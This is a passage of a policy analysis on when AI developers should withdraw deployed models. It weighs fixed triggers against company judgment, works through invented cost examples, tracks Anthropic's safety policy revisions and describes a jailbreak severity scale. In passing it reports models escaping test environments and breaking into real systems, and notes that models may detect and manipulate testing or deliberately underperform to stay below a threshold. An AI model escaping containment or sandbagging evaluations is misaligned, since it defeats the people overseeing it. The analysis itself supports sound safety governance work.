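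A system modeled on reactor licensing could start sooner. A developer could propose its own limits, such as the jailbreak success rate at which it would suspend a model, and justify them in a safety analysis. Once a regulator approved the limits, they would bind the developer. SB 1047 would also have had developers write their own shutdown conditions, but the NRC reviews reactor operators' limits and controls the restart. Limits for a model would be harder to justify than limits for a reactor. Engineers can calculate roughly what pressure a reactor vessel will withstand, but nobody can calculate how many casualties to expect from a model that was jailbroken in five of ten attempts.

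In July 2026 even the NRC proposed loosening some of its numerical limits by letting applicants offer alternatives to fixed licensing criteria. Many of those criteria reflect what engineers knew when the rules were written, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Numerical limits for AI models would go out of date much faster, so each approved limit would need an expiry date.

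The exceptions for cases where removal does more harm apply to AI models with little change. On Larkspur's Friday night, the hospital is like the ward with the faulty ventilator, because its staff may be safer with L4 than with no summaries. The longer a repair would take, the weaker the case for leaving the model on for other users. The rule on medical devices would let a regulator suspend L4 generally but leave it running in the hospital. Larkspur would get its hearing within 10 days, or within two days under the rule for food.

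## Choosing between a fixed trigger and judgment

Reactor operators shut a reactor down when a reading passes a limit in their licence, while carmakers mostly decide for themselves whether a defect is serious enough for a recall. A withdrawal rule for an AI model could follow either example. A fixed trigger will sometimes withdraw a safe model. Judgment usually leaves the decision with people who lose money when the model is withdrawn, so they may keep an unsafe one running. Which mistake is worse depends largely on how many alarms are serious and how much of the harm would fall on the company itself.

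### Deciding before the money is at stake

When an alarm is raised, a company's managers have reasons to leave a model up that they didn't have when they wrote the policy. The model may bring in most of the revenue, and withdrawing it would force whoever approved the launch to admit a mistake. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a similar point about letting AI companies police themselves. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September 2026, the company was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. A trigger fixed in advance is at least chosen before managers face the pressure of an alarm.

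Economists have a less obvious argument for fixed rules, which applies even to a decision-maker with no selfish motive. People act today on what they expect a policymaker to do tomorrow, and a policymaker who waits until tomorrow to decide can no longer influence those actions. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that the case for discretion had overlooked this. Until then, according to Fischer (1988), discretion seemed bound to win the debate over monetary policy, because a policymaker free to choose could always do what a good rule would have required.

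Their example is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If the government would never build dams there, sensible people would live elsewhere. But they know that once houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone can copy it, but if a government cancelled patents for that reason, there would soon be few new inventions.

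In the two-period version of the argument, people choose *x*₁ in the first period, partly in response to the policy π₂ they expect in the second. A policymaker who decides in the second period treats *x*₁ as settled and picks the best π₂ available. That policy is the best overall only if expecting π₂ did not affect *x*₁, or if *x*₁ does not affect how good the outcome is.

Customers of an AI model resemble the people building on the flood plain. Suppose they can keep a second model ready for $3 million. Withdrawing the main model then costs them $20 million, compared with $60 million if they have no fallback. An alarm comes in that has a 4% chance of being real. If it is real, leaving the model up would cause $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $40 million. If the customers have no fallback, even a selfless developer leaves the model up, because $40 million is less than $60 million.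 Customers who foresee this don't pay for a fallback, and society bears the expected harm of $40 million. If they had known that the developer would withdraw the model, they would have paid for the fallback, and the total cost would have been $23 million.

Kydland and Prescott stress that a developer who isn't short-sighted, and who weighs everything correctly when the time comes, still gets a worse result than one bound by a fixed rule. But the argument works only if customers believe the developer will follow the rule. Anthropic's change log lists five versions of its safety policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and a policy that changes that often is a poor basis for a hospital's spending plans. Major changes may come more slowly. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for it for about a year.

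Anthropic credits its old triggers with pushing it to build better classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. This is evidence for fixed triggers, but these ones led to extra safeguards, and nobody had to take a popular product offline to satisfy them.

### What outsiders and rivals can check

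A fixed trigger is also easier to apply. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas the meaning of a standard such as "unreasonable risk" is settled afterwards, when someone applies it to the facts. Rules generally take more work to write than standards but less to interpret, both for people deciding what to do and for the judge who later reviews what they did. People are also more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

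A major drawback of relying on judgment to withdraw a model is delay. An engineer can run a jailbreak ten times and count the successes within an hour, but deciding whether a risk is "unacceptable" takes a meeting, and the model stays online until the meeting ends. An outside researcher can also repeat the ten attempts and, if the company ignored the result, show that it did.

Kaplow's comparison implies that a rule is worth drafting carefully if it will be used often. Jailbreaks that produce material on a known list of prohibited subjects recur, so a developer has good reason to work out a precise trigger for them. A danger that nobody has seen before may occur only once, and a drafter could spend months on a trigger that never applies. Kaplow also points out that a rule need not be simple. A trigger can exempt hospitals or set different limits for malware and nerve agents, but this takes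 more drafting.

A fixed trigger also lets competitors check whether each is keeping its commitment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies a standard idea from game theory to the leading developers: each may do better by pressing on whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. A company considering a withdrawal can face the same problem. If one jailbreak works on three companies' models, the first to withdraw loses customers to the other two and protects hardly anyone, because attackers can switch too. If all three had adopted the same trigger, each could run the prompt on its rivals' models and see who had failed to act, which they couldn't do with a promise to keep risk "acceptably low".

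Anthropic accepted much of this reasoning in a June 2026 report on pausing AI development. According to Fudan University's summary, the report proposed a collective, conditional pause in which well-resourced laboratories in several countries would stop on the same terms and verify one another's compliance.

### How triggers miss, mislead and misfire

Drafters can only write triggers for dangers they have thought of. When Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, language models did little more than chat. They can now browse the web, run code and operate computers. Hacking is an example of how quickly a list of triggers can become outdated. Anthropic's policy had never made it a formal threshold, only an ability to be assessed, and GovAI noted that version 3.0 removed even that reference in February 2026. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*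 (Johnson, 2026) reports that the following summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped their test environments, and some broke into real systems.

Even when drafters anticipate the right danger, a threshold that seems precise when written may be hard to apply. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It added the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

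A trigger with serious consequences also gives people a reason to avoid meeting it. GovAI reports Anthropic's concern that its old policy gave it an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. Without lying, staff can commission another study, or train a filter on the prompts that the rule specifies, so that the model passes the test but fails when an attacker uses different prompts.

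False alarms do harm beyond the lost service. A compulsory shutdown can itself be dangerous, as reactor engineers found. If a trigger takes a model down every few weeks for no good reason, customers will complain, and the company will probably loosen the trigger, perhaps too far.

A precise rule may also be far too weak. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Anyone with access to the company's records could check this to the day. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the pause to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has suggested 60 to 90 days for a legal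 version of the rule. Critics who want development to stop altogether would object to that number too. A fixed number makes a rule easier to enforce, but people can disagree about the number as strongly as about an individual case.

### The pause that Anthropic stopped promising

The most prominent dispute over fixed triggers began in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* called the old commitment a "binary trigger".

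Anthropic feared that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in the lead and make the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted by Futurism). The company also said that governments had been slow to act and that some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

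Karnofsky doubted that Anthropic would persuade anyone by pausing alone. He expected such a pause to make the company look alarmist and to encourage its competitors, some of which would see an opportunity. He thought a pause could be right in some circumstances but did not trust himself to define them in advance.

The critics objected more to the earlier promise than to the decision itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the commitment and that breaking it made it harder to trust Anthropic later, and harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

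The promise had an exit clause. Under version 2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks the change was large, because Anthropic was now prepared to go first instead of waiting for another developer to do so.

This is close to the patent problem. A promise to pause brings a company goodwill early on and attracts recruits who might otherwise have stayed away. The sacrifice comes later, when breaking the promise may look like the best course for everyone. Mowshowitz says that almost nobody, including people who want Anthropic to pause, thinks it should do so purely because it once promised to. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and still wants the company held to account. Their position is consistent, because if a company can break a promise without consequences, rivals and regulators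 will have less reason to rely on the next company's promise.

GovAI changed its mind while studying Anthropic's new policy. Its first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have been a credible warning, and would have drawn more attention than a report that admits to high risk and defends continuing.

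On a closer reading GovAI compared three courses open to the company:

- Anthropic could keep the promise and actually pause, and so fall behind its rivals.
- It could keep the promise and use the exit clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
- It could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks.

GovAI preferred the last of these. It had never thought a pause likely, so it thought less had been lost than other critics did. It also valued the new Risk Reports, especially their coverage of models used only inside the company. But it noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it argued that a company that blames its retreat on a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

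One of those self-set goals was to build a system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished on October 6, almost three months early. This is an early indication that a company can meet a target that doesn't bind it, but the engineers presumably wanted to meet this one, and it took nothing away from customers.

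A better test of judgment came on November 30, when Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks, and longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Nolan reports that the delay was to training, while Johnson reports that it was to release. No trigger required the delay, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. That weakens the claim that investors always punish caution, though one morning's trading is weak evidence and the company was in a strong position. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit to being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. It is unclear whether this delay meets those conditions, since it may last only six weeks and the share price rose.

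Some critics reject the premise that a lone pause achieves nothing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an international agreement. If the negotiations failed, he would want work to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Whether such a signal would work depends on Chinese politics, and neither Lifland nor Karnofsky can settle that question from one company's experience.

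Anthropic's reasons for no longer promising to stop training are much weaker when applied to a model already in use. A developer that replaces its newest model with last year's version for a month loses sales, but its researchers keep working and it stays at the frontier. If the fault is specific to that model, the danger doesn't continue when customers switch to a rival. The reasons remain strong where rivals sell a model with the same dangerous ability, or where a withdrawal lasts so long that the lost revenue reduces research. They therefore do little to justify dropping the separate duty to replace a dangerous deployed model.

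### A hundred alarms

An example with invented figures shows when a crude trigger does better than a company's judgment. A developer receives 100 alarms about its model. Each withdrawal costs 20, all of which the company bears in lost sales and refunds. If an alarm is real and the model stays up, the harm is 1,000. The company bears a tenth of that through lawsuits and lost business, and other people bear the rest.

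| Number of alarms | Chance of being real | Expected harm if the model stays up | Company's share of that harm | Cost of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.5% | 5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 25 | 5% | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 40% | 400 | 40 | 20 |

A fixed trigger that withdraws the model at every alarm costs 100 × 20 = 2,000.

A company that follows its own interest withdraws the model only when its share of the expected harm exceeds 20, as it does for the five gravest alarms. Those five withdrawals cause a loss of 100. The company keeps the model deployed after the other alarms, so it adds an expected harm of 1,250 from the 25 alarms with a 5% chance and 350 from the 70 minor ones. The total loss is 1,700, so the company's judgment does better than the trigger even though the company ignores nine-tenths of the harm.

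Someone who counted everybody's losses would withdraw the model whenever the chance of real danger exceeded 2%, because at 2% the expected loss from leaving it deployed (2% of 1,000) equals the loss of 20 from withdrawing it. Under this rule, 30 withdrawals would lose 600 and the minor alarms left alone would lose 350, for a total of 950.

Suppose attackers improve, so that 55 alarms have a 0.5% chance of being real, 40 have a 5% chance and five still have a 40% chance. The trigger costs 2,000 as before. The company's judgment costs 275 + 2,000 + 100 = 2,375, and the best policy costs 1,175. The trigger is now better than the company's judgment, although neither the rule nor the company has changed.

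The ranking flips because the trigger and the company make different mistakes. The trigger withdraws the model for minor alarms, accepting a loss of 20 to avoid an expected harm of 5, for a net loss of 15 each time. The company ignores the 5% alarms, avoiding the loss of 20 but accepting an expected harm of 50, for a net loss of 30 each time. Since the company's mistake is twice as large, the trigger does better once there are more than half as many 5% alarms as minor ones. If five in every hundred alarms are grave, this happens when about 32 in every hundred are 5% alarms.

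A developer can rarely know these chances precisely, and a real trigger would rarely fire at every alarm. A trigger that could separate the minor alarms from the rest would match the best policy, at 950. In practice, the alarms in the middle matter most, because nearly any procedure will catch a 40% chance of disaster. The conflict between a company's interest and the public's does the most harm over risks that don't frighten the company's managers but that everyone else would find unacceptable.

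Another remedy is to make the company pay for more of the harm. If it had to pay more than 40% of the 1,000, its share of the expected harm from a 5% alarm would exceed 20, and it would choose the best policy out of self-interest, without any trigger. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and the worst harms from an AI model could be many times greater. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but insufficient on its own, and Amodei likewise wants regulation as well as liability.

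### Designs between the two

**A duty to act with a choice of remedy.** The rule requires the company to respond to every alarm that meets the trigger but lets it choose the response. In this version of the example, the company can install a filter that costs 5 and removes four-fifths of the risk. If the company is left entirely to itself, it does worse than before, with a total of 2,025 against 1,700. It still ignores the 5% alarms, and for the most serious ones it chooses the filter over a withdrawal because the filter is cheaper for the company, even though it leaves an 8% chance of disaster.

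If the company must respond to every alarm, the total falls to 1,220. Also requiring the remaining risk to be below 2% lowers the total to 895, because the company can use the filter for the lesser alarms but must withdraw the model for the five grave ones. A drafter who offers a choice of remedies should therefore state what the remedy must achieve. For a jailbreak, the condition could be that the prompt and its close variants fail in all of a set number of attempts.

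Under **withdrawal by default**, the model comes down when the trigger is met and stays down unless a named person signs a statement of why it should return. Suppose the review takes a day and an outage that short adds 2 to the total. If the reviewer restores service after only the 70 minor alarms, the total is 1,090. If the reviewer reasons as the company does and also restores it after the 5% alarms, the total is 1,890, which is worse than having no rule because the outages add to the total without achieving anything.

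So the reviewer needs a reason to take the public's side. The rule could require that the statement estimate the harm to outsiders and that a copy go to the board or a regulator. Publishing how often reviewers restore the model would also help. If they restore it 99 times in 100, either the trigger is too sensitive or the signature has become a formality. Customers with critical uses can keep their access during the review.

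**A duty to decide by a deadline** lets the company keep the model up but not put off the decision, as the FDA did for decades with antibiotics in animal feed. It doesn't change the company's motives, so in the example society would still lose 1,700 if the company was already deciding promptly. The duty helps by preventing delay, since leaving one of the five gravest alarms without a decision would raise the expected loss by 380.

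Anthropic's plan to review its delayed model in January is a deadline of this sort, and the model stays unreleased until the company is satisfied. A deployed model, however, keeps running if nobody acts. A deadline for a deployed model therefore needs a consequence, and the natural one is that the model is withdrawn if nobody has decided in time.

The companies have asked for an outside decision-maker in some form. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing and for government power to stop dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). OpenAI argued the same month that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must settle the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In November Amodei suggested that legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,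 decide when a pause is warranted.

Letting an outsider decide removes the company's conflict of interest but may introduce a different one. Suppose the press would blame an official for all of a disaster, while the official feels only a tenth of the loss from a withdrawal. Even for the most minor alarm, the official then weighs a loss of 2 from withdrawing the model against an expected harm of 5 from leaving it up, and so withdraws it all 100 times. The total loss is 2,000, the same as under the crude trigger. A ministry that wants its favored domestic developer to win might instead leave the model up every time.

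Private evaluators are less exposed to politics, but a company that chooses and pays its evaluator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. To prevent this, Anthropic's proposed framework would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

The table gives the total cost to society of each arrangement under both sets of alarms.

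| Arrangement | 70 minor, 25 middling, 5 grave | 55 minor, 40 middling, 5 grave |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw at every alarm | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Company decides | 1,700 | 2,375 |
| Company decides, with a filter available | 2,025 | 2,700 |
| Company must act but may choose the filter | 1,220 | 1,355 |
| Company must act and get the risk below 2% | 895 | 1,030 |
| Withdrawal by default, with a sound review in a day | 1,090 | 1,285 |
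| Official who feels a tenth of the cost of withdrawal | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Best possible choice, without a filter | 950 | 1,175 |

The exact totals depend on the invented costs, and the two best arrangements assume that somebody can estimate the risk reasonably well. The two arrangements are also easy to combine. Larkspur could keep a fixed trigger for jailbreaks that produce listed material, since those recur and an engineer can test them the same evening. The officer on call could then choose any remedy that defeats the prompt. For a danger that nobody had listed, any senior engineer could start a 24-hour clock. If neither the Chief Safety Officer nor a named deputy signed a reasoned decision before it ran out, Larkspur would withdraw L4 for everyone outside the critical-services list.

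## Deciding whether a trigger has been met

Even a precise trigger can be misjudged if the test uses a small sample. Larkspur's clause C requires the officer on call to act if a jailbreak works in at least five of ten attempts. A jailbreak with a true success rate of 40% would still meet that trigger in about 37% of tests, and one with a true rate of 60% would fall short in about 17%. With a hundred attempts and a threshold of fifty, these error rates fall to about 3% and 2%. Software can run a hundred attempts in little more time than ten.

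Other triggers are harder to measure. A rule can depend on a capability test result, a safeguard failure, harm that has already happened, or a breach of procedure.

| Trigger | Example | When someone can know | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test result | The model completes most of a set of hacking tasks | After days or months of testing | Testers miss an ability, or the task is easier than the real thing |
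| Failure of safeguards | A jailbreak works in 50 of 100 attempts | Within hours | The test covers too few attacks, or the output is harmless |
| Harm already done | An attacker used the model to disable a hospital's computers | After the event | Nobody can show what the model contributed |
| Breach of procedure | The company missed the date for a safety report | The same day | The breach has no bearing on danger |

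A breach of procedure is the easiest trigger to establish, because doing so usually only requires checking a date or a signature, but it is also the weakest evidence of danger. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late, and a rule that withdrew a model for that would have been pointless. Procedural triggers are more useful in support of other triggers. For example, Clause C created no duty if the engineer never ran the test. The drafter could add that a credible report counts as confirmed if nobody has tested it within two hours, so that Larkspur could not avoid the duty by skipping the test.

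Harm already done is the most persuasive evidence, but it comes too late for the first victims. Investigators must also work out whether the attacker could have done the same harm without the model. A developer that hosts its own model can check its logs, but there may be none if the attacker ran downloaded weights on a private computer.

### What a capability test can prove

Completing a hacking task shows that a model can do it, though a real attack may be harder. Failing is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have found the right prompts or tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A model that deliberately did badly could stay below a trigger until someone noticed.

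In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that ruling out this capability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It did not rely on those assessments alone, and also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public material from the company, concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. The claim may still have been true, since METR found only that the support for it was inadequate. But if a rule had required withdrawal unless the risk was demonstrably very low, the outcome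 would have depended on whether Anthropic or METR decided.

Thresholds for hacking are also challenging to set and evaluate, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), although every member of the Forum has a policy that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that company frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

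Given this record, a capability score is a reasonable ground for starting a review or adding safeguards, but a poor one for switching off a model automatically.

### A threshold rewritten twice in five months

Anthropic's policy classifies a model as "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated research. Crossing this threshold does not require anyone to withdraw the model, but the threshold is relevant to anyone drafting a withdrawal trigger because Anthropic has had great trouble stating it.

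Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic later accepted that this could mean either that AI's overall abilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. The second can happen without the first, because doubling the research effort doesn't necessarily double the progress.

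Version 3.1, in April, settled on the first meaning. Anthropic would now consider the threshold crossed in either of two situations:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI was progressing, or the company expected it to progress, at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Automation also had to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, in a way that could lead to still faster progress.

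In July, version 3.4 made the second situation harder to reach. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models.

An example with invented growth rates shows the difference between the April and July tests. Anthropic measures progress by combining growth in computing power with gains in efficiency. Suppose the best sustained rate before AI helped was ninefold a year. Growth in computing power then slows, and progress would drop to threefold a year without AI's help but stays at ninefold with it. At threefold a year, ninefold progress would take two years. AI has therefore doubled the rate of progress, which satisfies the numerical part of the April test. The July test requires two years of progress at the old ninefold rate in one year, which is 81-fold, so ninefold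 progress does not meet it.

Anthropic made the change after discussing cases like this, where overall progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. It reasoned that a steady trend might well continue without accelerating, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI rapidly improves its own successors. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

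That reasoning is sound but incomplete. The new comparison is also easier to check, because the best past rate is on record, while nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without AI tools. But the company raised its own threshold after people had described a situation in which the old wording might have applied. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI similarly began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

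When a company changes a threshold, it's hard for outsiders to tell whether it is fixing a bad one or avoiding an inconvenient one. A withdrawal rule could deal with this by keeping the old wording in force for existing models until someone outside the company approves the new wording. A contract that refers to a developer's threshold should specify which version applies.

### Measuring how safeguards fail

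Testers can measure a failure of safeguards more directly, because they can attack the model themselves. Their figures are not interchangeable, however.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For help with chemical weapons, its November 2026 results were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 13% chance of at least one success against Astra and 44% against Neon. A hundred attempts would raise the chance against Astra to about 76%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, and the developer may ban the account after the first few.

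FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Two resisted attack, and two could be jailbroken cheaply. MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, measures the gap between a model's safety in normal use and its safety under attack. A trigger based on that gap alone could miss a model that gives dangerous answers to anybody who asks, because an attack would hardly make it less safe.

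Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. This makes it harder for a company to pass by blocking only the prompts it knows about, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test exactly. A regulator could hold the questions and run the test itself.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A success rate doesn't show how serious a jailbreak is. A prompt that works every time may produce nothing more harmful than a textbook exercise. In July 2026, after a dispute with the US government over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for grading jailbreaks that help with hacking. It developed the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes the scale as modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security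 teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower if an expert has to pick out the parts that work.
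- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score. One that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential gets zero.

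The total places the jailbreak in one of five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

The assessor may raise the computed band, but nobody may lower it. The assessor might raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, no fix is possible soon, or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other known ones. This rule is a good answer to the worry that managers will understate a risk once money is at stake.

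The scale doesn't remove that worry, because scoring takes judgment. A company that wanted a low band could argue at the start that other tools can already do the same thing, and a score of zero for capability gain would end the assessment. Drawing on FAR.AI's dealings with developers, Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to researchers but dispute how severe a finding is, and decide on their own when to update their safeguards. The scale would at least narrow the dispute, because a researcher could ask the developer which other tool can do the same thing and then try it.

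Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, and no other tool could have, attackers would have gained a great deal and the jailbreak would have scored high on this axis. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. The second jailbreak is therefore CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

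A score can also rise without any change in the model. In the Larkspur case, only a researcher and an engineer had the prompt at 8:00 p.m. on Friday, so its discoverability score was low. After the forum post at 11:05, that score would have been the maximum. A rule that uses the scale therefore has to provide for rescoring whenever the facts change.

None of the five severity bands in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) requires the company to withdraw a model. For the most severe band, Anthropic promises to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" once it has confirmed the severity. It could keep that promise by adding a new filter, and it sets no deadline for confirming the severity or finishing the mitigations. Its example of this band is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, so serious harm might occur before the promise applies.

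The July draft probably has a later version. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria closely match three of the draft's four axes.

A drafter who wants a severity band to have consequences has to specify them separately. For example, Larkspur's policy could require the company to block a jailbreak rated CJS-3 or higher, or suspend the model, within four hours. The policy would need another scale for biological and chemical weapons, because the July draft of the CJS scale covers only hacking.

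### Absolute risk and added risk

The Log4Shell example depends on comparing the model with other tools. A model's absolute risk is the danger it poses with its safeguards in place, regardless of what other tools are available. Its added risk, which Anthropic calls marginal risk, is the part of that danger that would go away if the model were no longer available.

Whether a trigger has been met can depend on whether the rule measures absolute risk or added risk. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models that together create a 3% chance of a disaster each year, 1% through each. If one company withdraws its model, most of the attackers switch to the other two, and the total falls only to 2.9%. Each model then has an absolute risk of 1% and an added risk of 0.1%. If the rule requires withdrawal above 0.5% absolute risk, all three companies must withdraw their models. If the 0.5% limit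 applies to added risk instead, none of them has to, even though withdrawing all three models together would remove the whole 3%.

Added risk has another weakness as a trigger, because it can fall without making anyone safer. Log4Shell deserves its low score today largely because defenders know about it and can find it with ordinary scanners. But if a second chatbot also explains how to make a nerve agent, the added risk of the first falls while the danger to the public rises. Ending the assessment when a model adds no capability therefore suits software flaws, which people can patch, much better than weapons.

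The result also depends on which other tools the model is compared with. When Anthropic examined the reported jailbreak of Fable 5, it found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the jailbreak added little. But a developer can withdraw its own older models too, and if the comparison includes them, each release makes the next one look safer. A withdrawal rule should compare the model only with tools that would remain available if everyone bound by the rule complied. Under one company's policy, those include its rivals' models, but under a law that binds every developer in a country, they are mainly foreign models and weights people have already downloaded.

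Anthropic uses both measures. Its Risk Reports must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even where the company's own contribution is limited. A Risk Report could therefore describe a model as a serious danger even if its only recorded jailbreaks are CJS-0. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a model policy based on the EU's Code of Practice, uses a comparison for theft. It drops a security duty for models inferior to one whose weights are already public, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing them.

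A company acting alone should preferably use added risk, since it estimates how much a withdrawal would reduce risk. A law that covers all the leading developers should use absolute risk. Otherwise, each developer could argue that its model adds little risk because the others offer similar models.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a developer receives 1,000 alarms in a year and 20 of them are real. Its test for identifying real alarms catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the false ones. The test therefore flags 18 real alarms and 49 false ones, and misses two real ones. It is right about 95% of the time, but only 18 of the 67 alarms it flags, or 27%, are real. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When real cases are rare, even a small error rate on the many false ones can produce more flags than the real cases do.

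Automatic shutdowns would happen more than once a week, and in nearly three out of four cases there would be no danger. They could still be worthwhile, because in the earlier cost example withdrawal was justified whenever the chance of real danger exceeded 2%. But the company would probably loosen a trigger that fired so often.

A better catch rate hardly helps. If the test caught all 20 real alarms, 29% of the flagged ones would be real. Cutting the false flags from 5% to 1% would raise that share to about 65%, even if the test still missed two real alarms. But the catch rate and the false-flag rate usually rise and fall together. Anthropic's improved filter for Fable 5 blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

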